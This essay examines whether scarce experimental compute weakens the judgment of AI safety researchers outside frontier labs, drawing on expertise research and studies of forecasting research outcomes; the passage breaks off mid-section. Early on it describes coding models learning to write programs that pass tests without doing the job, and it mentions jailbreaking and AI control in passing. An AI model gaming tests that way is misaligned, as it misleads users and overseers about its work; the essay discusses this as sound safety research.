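# Does limited experimental compute hold back the research intuition of AI safety researchers?

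## What is research intuition, and why might compute matter to it?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of this work is now empirical. Researchers train or question AI models, measure what the models do, and revise their ideas. Many of them believe that good judgment about which ideas will succeed and which results look wrong comes from running a large number of experiments. But experiments on AI models take computing power, and the companies that build the models have far more of it than anyone else. If these researchers are right, those who work outside the companies may have weaker judgment as well as fewer results.

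A typical experiment can be described in a few sentences. The AI company Anthropic lists dozens on its *Alignment Science Blog*, including one from October 2025 on "inoculation prompting". A model can learn to cheat from examples of cheating. A coding model, for instance, may learn to write programs that pass the tests without doing the job. The researchers asked whether changing the training prompts could prevent this. They trained a model on examples of such cheating, but with prompts that openly asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat.

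Even a project this tidy requires decisions that textbooks don't cover. Someone had to suspect that the idea was worth trying, then choose a kind of cheating, a model and a comparison. If the cheating had fallen by half instead, they would also have had to judge whether the effect was real or an accident of wording.

### Judgment, taste and intuition

Research judgment is the ability to make open-ended decisions like these well. Researchers often call it research taste, but they define it differently. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as judging which experiments are worth running before their results are known. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research taste in AI models, includes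 choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. The wide definition is the useful one here because a researcher can also reach a good decision slowly, by reasoning from what is known about how models work.

Research intuition is the fast, unreasoned part of a researcher's judgment, such as the feeling that an idea is promising or a result is suspicious before they can say why. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) traces one account of intuition to Herbert Simon, who defined it as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Simon and a colleague estimated that chess masters recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them. On this account, intuition has to be learned, and for an experimental scientist the obvious source of patterns is experiments. Kahneman and Klein also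 conclude that a person's sense of being right is not a reliable sign that they are right.

Judgment can also be divided into tactical and strategic, which differ in how soon a researcher finds out about a mistake. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste in language models, compares strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it. Tactical judgment concerns the next experiment or the reading of a result, and feedback on it arrives within hours or days. Strategic judgment concerns which problem or project to take on, and feedback takes months or years. In the cheating experiment, choosing a fair comparison was a tactical judgment, while deciding that the wording of training prompts deserved a project at all was a strategic one.

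A researcher makes a decision, sees the outcome and adjusts, and the length of this feedback loop limits how many lessons they can get in a year. More computing power shortens some loops a good deal, so a result that would have arrived tomorrow can arrive this afternoon. It does much less to help a field find out sooner that a whole line of work was a dead end.

### Compute, access and who is outside

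Experimental compute is the computing power, or the paid use of models, that goes into research experiments rather than serving customers or training products. The amount varies widely. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a machine-learning project outside alignment, ran all but one of its experiments on a single laptop, paid roughly $3 to $21 in model fees for most of them, and had a total spending limit of $150. Jaffe and Sherburn allow 40 hours on one H100, a specialised Nvidia chip, for each attempt at a research task. Training a frontier model from scratch in 2025 took more than 100,000 such chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Alignment researchers mostly start from a model somebody else has trained, so their experiments cost far less.

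What researchers can do also depends on their kind of access to a model. With API access, they send inputs to the model over the internet and receive its outputs, and can sometimes train it a little further. With access to the weights, the internal numbers that determine how the model behaves, they can study its workings or retrain it without restriction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) defines an "open-weight" model as one whose weights outsiders can download, run and adapt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some alignment research, and some interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), needs the weights. Many projects combine the two kinds of access. For *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of what happens to models trained on insecure code, the researchers retrained two of OpenAI's GPT models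 through the company's API and two open-weight Qwen models through Tinker, a training service.

Researchers need some kinds of access that money can't buy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between access to a model, information about it, and time to work with it, all of which can run short. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that outside testers often share one API connection with a usage cap, and that some now get days with a new model instead of weeks. A larger computing grant would not lift the cap or move the release date.

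A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models. According to the *AI safety technical research career review*, technical safety researchers generally work at the major labs, in universities or at independent nonprofits. Outside researchers are those not employed by a frontier lab. They include academics, nonprofit employees, independent researchers and most fellows on short programs that train newcomers. The distinction is blurry because some fellows work with lab staff on lab projects.

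### The argument in four links

*You can't skip exploration* (Sourbut, 2025) gives the fullest account of how experiments might produce judgment. Sourbut thinks that research progress depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. In his view, choosing well depends on taste, which comes from experience in a particular field and not from general cleverness. Taste also goes out of date as the field changes, which happens quickly in AI. On this view, the taste of a researcher who stopped experimenting would get worse even if they forgot nothing.

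Sourbut is writing about research in general and about what AI might do to it. To reach a conclusion about safety researchers outside the labs, the argument needs four links:

1. Less compute means fewer or smaller experiments.
2. Fewer or smaller experiments mean less feedback.
3. Less feedback means worse judgment.
4. Worse judgment means worse safety research.

The link between scarce compute and fewer informative experiments should be checked, even if it seems obvious. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that offers researchers free computing power, says on its *Compute Cluster* page that the expense of large models is one reason many people outside industry cannot pursue advanced safety research. But the link would not hold if outsiders ran as many informative experiments as lab staff do, or if they ran out of something else first, such as good data or skilled colleagues. *Resource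 Democratization* (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between universities and industry. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, adds from the same survey that academics spent less on compute but reported using similar amounts of hardware, though they said more often that their needs were outgrowing their access. However, the survey covered AI researchers of all sorts, and those who study the largest models are more likely to be short of compute.

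Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra time and extra chips are not interchangeable. With more time, a researcher can learn from one result before planning the next experiment, whereas more chips only allow more experiments at once. Forty one-hour experiments run in sequence on one chip give a researcher up to forty chances to change course, while the same experiments run at once on forty chips take an hour and give one. A large compute budget can therefore produce many results but few lessons. More experiments would also not improve intuition if researchers learned as much from studying a handful closely as from running many, or if they could get the same lessons secondhand. Small models may give feedback sooner than large ones, and so more of it, but that feedback could mislead researchers if large models behave differently. Evidence that lessons from small models carry over to large ones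 would remove that worry.

Feedback improves judgment only under certain conditions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that experience builds expertise when it brings immediate, accurate feedback, and that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable. Alignment experiments may be too noisy for this, or their lessons may become outdated too quickly. A researcher could then run thousands of them and become more confident without judging much better. The direct test would compare the decisions of people who have run many experiments with those of otherwise similar people who have run few. If the two groups chose equally well, the claim that running experiments improves judgment would fail. This test requires a way to measure how good decisions are, which is hard to find. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score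 research proposals and estimated that the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, when chance agreement would be about 50%.

The last link, that poor judgment leads to poor research, seems fairly clear. Baig and colleagues observe that some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and that a bad initial direction can waste a great deal of time. But the link could fail if a supervisor chose the project, or if a machine tried so many ideas that nobody needed to be good at guessing which would succeed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working on measurable alignment failures, such as deception, had found a method that outperformed the ideas of experienced researchers. That is a serious challenge to the link wherever progress can be measured, but in much of safety research it can't be. Baig and colleagues give the example of forecasting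 the risks of future AI systems, where nobody can just run an idea to see whether it works.

### Limited output and limited learning

Scarce compute could limit researchers' output or their learning, and people who complain about it often conflate the two. When output is limited, a researcher has a good question but cannot answer it, because the experiment costs too much or needs weights that a company will not share. The testers who hit their usage cap before a model's release are in this position, and we can't infer from it whether they have good judgment. When learning is limited, the researcher has missed so many rounds of trial and correction that they never think of the good question, or they mistake a false result for a true one.

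Extra compute relieves limits on a researcher's output almost as soon as it arrives. It improves poor judgment more slowly, because the researcher will at first use it on badly chosen experiments and benefit only as they learn from them. A good mentor might improve that judgment without any extra compute, but the researcher would still be unable to run large experiments.

They also require different evidence. A count of important papers from inside and outside the labs measures output, and lab staff could produce far more of them without having better judgment than anyone else. Isolating judgment requires giving people equal resources and seeing what they choose to do with them. Jaffe and Sherburn's test does this by giving each participant, human or AI, the same chip for the same number of hours and having the same AI agent write all the code. Differences in the score therefore come largely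 from how participants choose and interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then express taste as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score in half the computing time is counted as having twice the expert's taste.

That way of counting makes the four-link argument more uncomfortable. A researcher with a huge compute budget can make up for some bad guesses by running more experiments, but one with forty hours on one chip can't. If the argument holds, the researchers who most need good judgment have the fewest chances to acquire it. It is also conceivable that researchers on a tight budget develop better judgment because they learn to think harder before each run.

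### Other explanations of good judgment

If lab researchers do choose better experiments than outsiders, compute would be only one possible reason. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a frontier lab lists the models, compute and infrastructure among the attractions, along with experienced colleagues and mentorship. A new employee gets all of these at once. What colleagues pass on is partly tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully write down and usually learn by working together. A simple comparison of insiders with outsiders therefore cannot separate the effect of compute from that of colleagues.

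The same writer thinks a PhD is a uniquely good place to develop research taste, and that most of the promising safety agendas began outside the frontier labs. The writer's example is AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered before labs took it up. This is one person's impression, and it concerns strategic judgment, where extra compute speeds up feedback least. Labs could still be better places to learn tactical judgment, but the impression counts against the simple view that more compute leads to better ideas.

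Reading takes fewer resources than working with a mentor or using a cluster. Published work clearly teaches people something, but Sourbut doubts that reading is enough, because an account of an experiment carries much less information than doing one. Sourbut also allows that some people acquire taste more readily than others, which would make them better judges on the same budget.

It would also give the labs something to select for. Many more people want to join their safety teams than the teams can hire, according to the researcher who was about to join one. Selection starts even earlier, at programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to the field with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer puts its admission rate close to Harvard's. An employer with that many applicants can hire people whose judgment is already good. Its staff would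 then outscore outsiders on a fair test even if they had learned nothing from their computing budgets.

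## How could running more experiments improve a researcher's judgment?

Selective hiring could explain why researchers with good judgment are concentrated in certain places, but not how they developed it. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, compared a researcher's intuition to a neural network. A network starts with roughly random settings and makes poor predictions. A training program compares its prediction on each example with the right answer and adjusts the settings slightly, and after enough varied examples the predictions become good. Nanda thinks research intuition improves in much the same way. Talent plays a part, but people mostly develop intuition by seeing how ideas and experiments turn out.

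Research judgment is hard to learn because researchers see so few examples. Tactical mistakes show up sooner than strategic ones, but Nanda thinks each lesson about which experiment to run next, or when to drop a failing line of work, still takes weeks. An experiment's result can arrive the next morning, but it doesn't show whether a different experiment would have taught the researcher more. That becomes clear only as the project goes on, if at all.

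Researchers can develop judgment from their own projects, their mentors' opinions and published papers. Learning from their own projects resembles reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system acts and later gets feedback on how well it did. This is slow, but the feedback comes from actual results. A mentor's opinion is more like a labelled example in supervised learning, where someone supplies the right answer immediately, but it is only as reliable as the mentor. Published papers provide many examples from other people's work, but they are skewed towards successes because researchers seldom publish failed ideas.

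Because examples are scarce, Nanda emphasizes learning more from each one by writing down a prediction before every experiment, keeping a log, and holding a post-mortem afterwards. For example, a researcher testing whether different prompts stop a coding model from cheating might write that they are 70% sure cheating will fall by at least half, and why. If it falls by only a tenth, they can use the note to check whether their reasoning was wrong, the code had a bug, or they were unlucky. Only a mistake in reasoning should change how they choose future experiments. Without the note, they would remember a disappointing result and perhaps persuade themselves that they had half expected it. For beginners' projects lasting one to five days, Nanda recommends spending at least an hour on the post-mortem.

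Making predictions also guards against overconfidence. In Nanda's experience, researchers usually become confident in their intuitions well before that confidence is justified. Nanda still doesn't advise them to hold back, because confidence helps people persevere and seeing an exciting idea fail is a good way to correct overconfidence.

On this account, intuition is only part of research taste. Researchers also need to understand how models work and know what the field has already tried, and Nanda thinks they can learn much of this from reading and conversation, which require no compute.

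### Many experiments on little compute

Ethan Perez works at Anthropic and also supervises projects outside it. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) gives rough weights to the qualities of a strong collaborator. Speed of implementation, which includes running many experiments, gets 45%, while high-level direction gets 10%. A collaborator who is doing really well has more results each week than an hour's meeting can cover. Perez thinks this kind of work often rewards tinkering more than cleverness or knowledge. There are usually many reasonable ideas to try, and the first one that works may be the fifth or the twentieth on the list.

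Perez adds that people who run many experiments become much better at choosing which to run, so that "there's a strong rich get richer effect". Perez has watched many newcomers learn, but this is still an impression. The people who run the most experiments may have had better judgment to begin with, or may work harder.

The same list of qualities includes designing experiments so well that one is "rarely compute or experiment-time bottlenecked", especially early in a project. Perez gets there by trying each idea in its cheapest form first, in roughly this order:

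1. Send 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window, rewriting the instructions as mistakes appear.
2. Add between one and ten hand-picked examples of the desired behavior to the prompt.
3. Find a larger set of labelled examples and put as many as possible into the prompt.
4. Have the model answer many times and keep the best answer, using another model as the judge.
5. Retrain the model on examples of the behavior.
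6. Use reinforcement learning, which needs more time, more compute and more complicated code.

Perez estimates that finding the quickest way to test ideas can yield at least ten times as much information per unit of time. A researcher should skip a quick test, such as trying an idea in a chat window, only for a very strong reason. If the idea fails there, the researcher has learned something using little time or compute and can soon move on to the next one.

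Some experiments need a long run, and Perez advises keeping the frequent ones under about 16 hours. The researcher can then start a job in the evening, read the results in the morning, and spend the day preparing the next one. To fit the limit, they can use a smaller model or test on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. On this schedule, they get one round of results a day whether a job takes four hours or fourteen, so they would learn little more with faster chips unless they had other jobs waiting to run.

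Perez excludes interpretability from this advice and treats the choice of project as a separate matter. Perez often sets the direction for junior collaborators, who may then run hundreds of experiments without practising how to choose a project. Someone at a company that makes models may also underestimate what others pay to use them. But Nanda similarly describes interpretability as a field with short feedback loops where beginners need only modest compute. Their agreement is more persuasive because both work at frontier labs and could easily have told newcomers to find a bigger cluster. Still, it applies best to people starting out. Nanda tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of compute, and researchers who avoid large training runs won't develop intuition for them.

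Sourbut thinks research progress depends on three things, and compute directly raises only one of them, the number of experiments. Perez's small tests let a researcher run more experiments with the same compute, and Nanda's logs and predictions help the researcher learn more from each one. If the total learned is simply the number of experiments times the lessons from each, someone who runs half as many experiments but learns twice as much from each learns as much overall. Sourbut doesn't commit to that simple formula, and at some point further reflection on a handful of results must stop yielding new lessons. Sourbut also thinks that hard reasoning can make up for weak taste to some extent, but probably with steeply diminishing returns.

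### What a budget buys

The number of experiments a researcher can run depends heavily on the price of each one. Suppose a researcher has $15,000 a month for compute. That pays for 3,000 runs at $5 each, 150 at $100, or 3 at $5,000. Suppose too that each of their projects lasts four months, so they find out three times a year whether they chose a good one.

Now suppose they want to know whether their judgment is any good. Before each run they predict which of two equally likely results will occur. A person who is guessing will be right half the time, and this researcher is really right 60% of the time. Telling the two apart takes a surprisingly large number of predictions. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill (on a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting the skill if it exists, the number is:

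n = [(1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two standards, the square roots measure how much the score can vary by chance, and the 0.10 is the difference between 60% and 50%.

| What the researcher predicts | Verdicts per year | Time to collect 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Results of $5 runs | 36,000 | About 2 days |
| Results of $100 runs | 1,800 | About 6 weeks |
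| Results of $5,000 runs | 36 | Over 5 years |
| Success of four-month projects | 3 | About 65 years |

The top row overstates how much a researcher can learn from $5 runs, because nobody can think properly about 3,000 results a month, or 150 every working day. If the researcher can make a careful prediction and study the outcome ten times a day, they can learn from about 200 results a month. Their attention is then the limit for runs that cost less than $75, and money is the limit for more expensive runs. If their budget doubled, they would learn nothing more from $5 runs, but they could learn from 200 results a month instead of 150 with $100 runs, and from 6 instead of 3 with $5,000 runs. So extra compute can help researchers develop tactical judgment much faster, but mainly those whose questions need expensive experiments.

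More compute improves strategic judgment far less. If a researcher spends one month of each four-month project waiting for jobs to finish, unlimited compute would cut the project to three months and provide four verdicts a year instead of three. Collecting 194 verdicts would still take more than 48 years.

Shorter projects would help more. Nanda suggests that people working up to full projects spend a week or two on an idea, then switch to another unless it is going very well. At that pace, a researcher could test 25 to 50 ideas in a 50-week year without extra compute. Each test would be less informative, however, because two weeks may be enough to show that an idea is unworkable, but not that it would have made any AI system safer.

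The 194 predictions are needed to prove skill, and a researcher can acquire skill without being able to prove it. One memorable failure may teach more than fifty routine successes. A researcher who was right 75% of the time would also need only about 29 predictions to prove skill. On the other hand, results from one project tend to be correlated, so 194 related predictions provide less evidence than 194 independent ones. Comparing two researchers takes even more predictions, about 388 from each to distinguish one who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. Hardly anyone, inside or outside the labs, therefore sees enough results in a career to know how good they are at choosing projects.

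### When experience can be trusted

Counting verdicts makes sense only if each one teaches the researcher something true. Kahneman and Klein, like Larrick and Feiler, think this takes a regular environment and quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein add that people need long practice. Fire commanders have all three. A burning building usually shows warning signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether they read them correctly. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers lack a regular environment, so decades of trading don't give them reliable hunches. If public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

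People can learn from situations that follow regular patterns even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but over time they learn which bets are favorable. Similarly, noise in experiments doesn't by itself prevent researchers from improving their judgment, as long as there is a pattern underneath it.

Alignment research seems to partly meet the conditions. Researchers who work as Perez recommends get quick tactical feedback. There are also regularities to learn. Perez advises plotting results about language models on logarithmic scales because many of them then fall on clean, predictable lines. But the models change every few months, and a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, found that expertise develops more readily when the thing being judged stays the same. Shanteau found good expert judgment among physicists and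 mathematicians, and poor judgment among clinical psychologists and personnel selectors. It isn't obvious which group people who study the behavior of language models belong in. Nobody seems to have directly measured how regular or prompt the feedback in alignment research is, so the argument relies on what practitioners report.

Quick feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early-twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease and grew more confident with each new case.

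Nanda describes a milder case in AI safety. The inventors of one method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge thought it worked by pushing the model's internal activity in a meaningful direction. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the push was so strong that it broke the model. The inventors needed this comparison to find their mistake. If they had spent more compute on repeating the original experiment, it would have kept succeeding, and each success might have made their intuition worse by making them surer of the wrong explanation.

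Even honest failures may teach less than the learning account assumes. One commenter on Perez's post argued that researchers gain little general knowledge from failing to make a single idea work, because it is so hard to show that an idea in deep learning is false. The idea may have been bad, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong settings. The commenter still favored trying many ideas quickly, in order to find the one deep insight that generalizes. That is a good reason to run many experiments, but it has more to do with finding insights than with improving judgment.

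Some errors persist no matter how much experience a researcher has. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many subjects various psychological experiments would need. The experts answered by intuition and chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules. Presumably their own research had never corrected them, since when a small study misses a real effect, its results look the same as if there were no effect. Tversky and Kahneman recommended calculating the sample size instead of relying on intuition. Some of what people call research taste may also be better replaced by calculation, which an outside researcher can do as well as anyone.

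Strategic judgment benefits least from running more experiments. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are often expert in some of their tasks but not in others, and have trouble telling which are which. Financial analysts and psychotherapists may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman thinks success with short-term judgments can make such people overconfident about long-term ones. Similarly, a researcher with a large cluster who has spent a year correctly predicting overnight results might trust their sense of which problems matter, even though almost nothing that year had tested it.

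A researcher's judgment can take a long time to test, as Nanda's change of mind shows. Nanda was once very excited about fully reverse-engineering neural networks, which means working out everything that happens inside them in terms a person could follow. By 2025 Nanda considered that goal basically doomed and favored more modest uses of interpretability. Nanda had also hoped that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into recognizable concepts, would transform the field, but concluded that they had not. Nanda reached both conclusions by reviewing the work of many groups. More chips might have produced some of those groups' results sooner, but no single overnight run could have settled either question.

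### How much does practice explain?

The idea that expertise comes from accumulated practice comes largely from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violin students how much they had practised. By age 20 the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, against about 7,800 for the good players and 4,600 for the least accomplished. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance. If the same were true of research, people who could run only a tenth as many experiments as their peers would be at a serious disadvantage.

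Macnamara and colleagues (2014) tested the idea by combining 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants. They counted any structured activity designed to improve performance as deliberate practice. According to the corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), practice explained 14% of the variation in performance overall, with 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. The overall figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, so someone who practised one standard deviation more than average would be expected to perform about a third of a standard deviation better than average. That is a real advantage, but many people who practised less could still perform better.

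The 1% figure for professions is weak evidence about researchers, because it rests on only seven results from 321 people, who were computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers, not scientists. The comparison by predictability is more useful. In the original analysis, practice explained 24% of the variation in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air. Kahneman and Klein would expect this pattern. If it carries over to research, practice should improve how well researchers read a familiar kind of graph more than how well they choose a project.

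Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained 20% of the variation in performance in studies that interviewed people about their past practice, but only 5% in studies that used logs kept at the time. Successful people may remember practising more than they did, or the two kinds of study may differ in other ways. Either way, the gap is a reason for some caution when senior researchers attribute their taste to the number of experiments they ran.

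Ericsson and Harwell (2019) argue in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that the meta-analysis defined deliberate practice too loosely. The original definition requires a qualified teacher who designs tasks for a particular student, a goal the student can picture, immediate feedback, and repeated attempts that come closer to the goal. Ericsson complained in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020) that the looser definition excludes little except play. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met their criteria, the share explained by practice rose to 29%, or 61% after a correction for imprecise measurement.

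Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing the definition. In an earlier response, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with a double-blind procedure and did not reproduce its core finding. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about how much practice explains, but Ericsson's point about the kind of practice still holds, and nobody in the dispute thinks that hours of practice alone are enough.

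Hambrick and colleagues distinguish improvement within a person from differences between people, which is the most important distinction for the question about compute. They accept that training is necessary and can improve a person's performance enormously, but the people who have trained most aren't necessarily the best. In one study, chess players reported needing anywhere from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours to reach master level. So even if Nanda and Perez are right that each researcher improves by running experiments, lab staff could be no better judges than outsiders who have run far fewer. Any gap could be especially hard to see among people who have already passed a demanding selection. Among elite athletes, practice explained only 1% of the differences in performance, partly because these athletes resemble one another so closely.

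If someone found a correlation between compute and judgment, it would also be hard to interpret. People tend to keep doing what they are good at, so ability can lead to practice as well as result from it. In research, a few good early results can win someone a job or a grant, and with it a larger compute budget. Perez's rich-get-richer effect would then partly reflect better judgment leading to more compute.

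Ericsson and Harwell also distinguish deliberate practice from two lesser kinds. Purposeful practice is trying to improve without a teacher who knows the best methods. Naive practice is just doing the activity or one's job. By this standard, running experiments because a project needs them is naive practice, however much compute they use. Writing down predictions and holding post-mortems makes it purposeful, and a good mentor who sets the exercises brings it close to deliberate practice. A fellow who predicts the results of twenty $5 runs and reviews the misses with a mentor may well learn more than a lab engineer who launches twenty $5,000 runs that somebody else planned.

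## How good is experienced researchers' judgment when it is tested?

If running experiments builds judgment, researchers who have run many should be good at guessing which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using ideas and results from published papers. Each question describes two ideas for solving the same problem, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training), and lists the benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores) used to compare them. The task is to say which idea won on more benchmarks, and the published results determine the correct answer.

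### Choosing between two ideas

Twenty-five experts in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, were asked to pick the better idea in 45 pairs. Five experts judged the pairs on each of five topics, including alignment. On average the experts had written 18.6 papers, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they were judging. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote on each topic picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin toss would.

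But the test had only 45 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points, so the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. A panel with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer right about one time in twelve. For a panel with a true accuracy of 70%, the chance is well below 1%. The result therefore rules out strong skill on questions like these, but not modest skill.

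Wen and colleagues also looked at the best expert on each topic, and together these five people got 60% right. This result gives no reason to think that even the best experts were doing more than guessing, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same 45 pairs. If five people toss coins for nine pairs each, the highest scorer will get about 69% right on average. The experts' answers overlapped more than coin tosses would, which lowers that figure only slightly.

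Each expert's answer matched the majority on their topic 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward it, but the difference is too large to put down to luck. Experts on the same topic apparently shared some opinions about what a promising idea looks like, and on these pairs those opinions were no better than guesses. Mathematical complexity may be one reason. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, and the experts often chose that idea anyway.

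The pairs were also unusually hard. Wen and colleagues describe them as a challenging part of a much larger test set, and their AI system scored 64% on these pairs, compared with 77% on the full set. Some of the difficulty probably comes from using published papers, because both ideas in a pair had seemed good enough for someone to implement and report. In their daily work, researchers also reject many ideas that would never get that far, and they may be quite good at this even if they struggle to choose between two publishable ideas.

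### What a model learned from other people's results

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to do the task, using 6,000 pairs of older ideas, each labelled with the winner. They also let it search for earlier papers. On 1,585 test pairs in which at least one idea was newer than anything in the model's training data, its accuracy rose from about 52% to 77%. On the experts' 45 pairs, it got 29 right, seven more than the experts' majority vote. That seven-pair lead could partly be luck, but 1,585 pairs are too many for luck to explain the 77% accuracy.

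The scoring was stricter for the model than for the experts. Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. The experts saw each pair once. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%, so even the untrained model may have had a little skill at the task.

The model reached 77% without running any experiments. It learned from published results, which had taken a good deal of compute to produce. This is direct evidence that published results contain much of the information needed to predict which idea will perform best, and it counts against the view that researchers can get such information only by running experiments themselves.

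It is less clear whether people could extract the same information. GPT-4.1 had already been trained on a huge amount of text about AI before it saw the 6,000 pairs, and that seems to have helped. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on the same pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knew more about recent research. Past results may teach a beginner much less than they teach someone who already understands the field.

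But the 25 experts did understand the field. They had read many papers and presumably run many experiments, yet their majority vote was not detectably better than chance. So experimental compute can't explain the model's advantage over them. The model may have done better because of how it was trained. Thousands of times, a program compared its answer on a pair with the actual winner and corrected it. People seldom get this practice from reading papers, because they usually see the result in the abstract before they have had a chance to predict it.

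A researcher could train the way the model did by looking at each pair of ideas with the results hidden, predicting the winner, and checking the answer immediately. At nine minutes a pair, 6,000 pairs would take about 910 hours, or 23 full working weeks, and require no chips. Because each pair includes a loser, the exercise would partly correct for the shortage of failures in published work, although it would only cover losing ideas that someone thought worth including in a published comparison. Nobody seems to have tested whether people improve at this with practice. If they do, it would substitute for some of the experience that outside researchers lack.

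Wen and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1, before fine-tuning, scored 39% on a sample of 600 pairs when it could consult the abstracts of related papers, and 53% when it could consult summaries of the full papers. The abstracts made it favor older ideas. Fine-tuning on outcomes alone improved its accuracy, but fine-tuning on its own written reasoning left it at about 48%, even though they kept only the reasoning that had led to correct answers. They suspect the reasoning was poor, since the untrained model was often right by chance.

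The model may have learned superficial tricks. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose tricks, such as favoring ideas with more advanced mathematics, and kept 289 that they could check. The original model's accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where a trick would give the wrong answer, compared with 81% where it would give the right one. The model therefore used some of these tricks but did not depend on them. Wen and colleagues also tested it on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out. It got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but 33 pairs are too few to settle much.

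A follow-up shows that the model being trained needn't be large. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%. The much larger GPT-5 scored 61% without special training. The study used the same strict scoring, so chance was again about 25%.

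This test is less of a forecast than the earlier one because the training ideas and the test ideas came from the same years, so the small model could have learned which techniques were performing best at the time. On more demanding tests, the best version scored lower, getting 67.5% on the questions that Wen and colleagues wrote and only 49% on pairs from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. GPT-5 got 46% on those pairs. What the small model learned in one field carried over only partly to others, much as Sourbut expects of human taste.

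Mule and colleagues also trained some versions to explain their choices. The version that did best on both of the harder tests tended to give poor explanations. It often explained a choice by calling the idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Like the nurses who could spot infections before they could explain how, it may have recognized real patterns that it couldn't put into words. It may also have guessed each idea's age from its style and picked the newer one, since newer methods usually win. A researcher who did that would score well on such tests but be little help in choosing between two new ideas.

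### When nobody knows the right answer

Predicting benchmark scores is only a small part of what alignment researchers do. They also have to decide which projects are worth months of work, and there are no benchmark results to check those choices against. Baig and colleagues therefore measured how often experienced safety researchers agree with one another.

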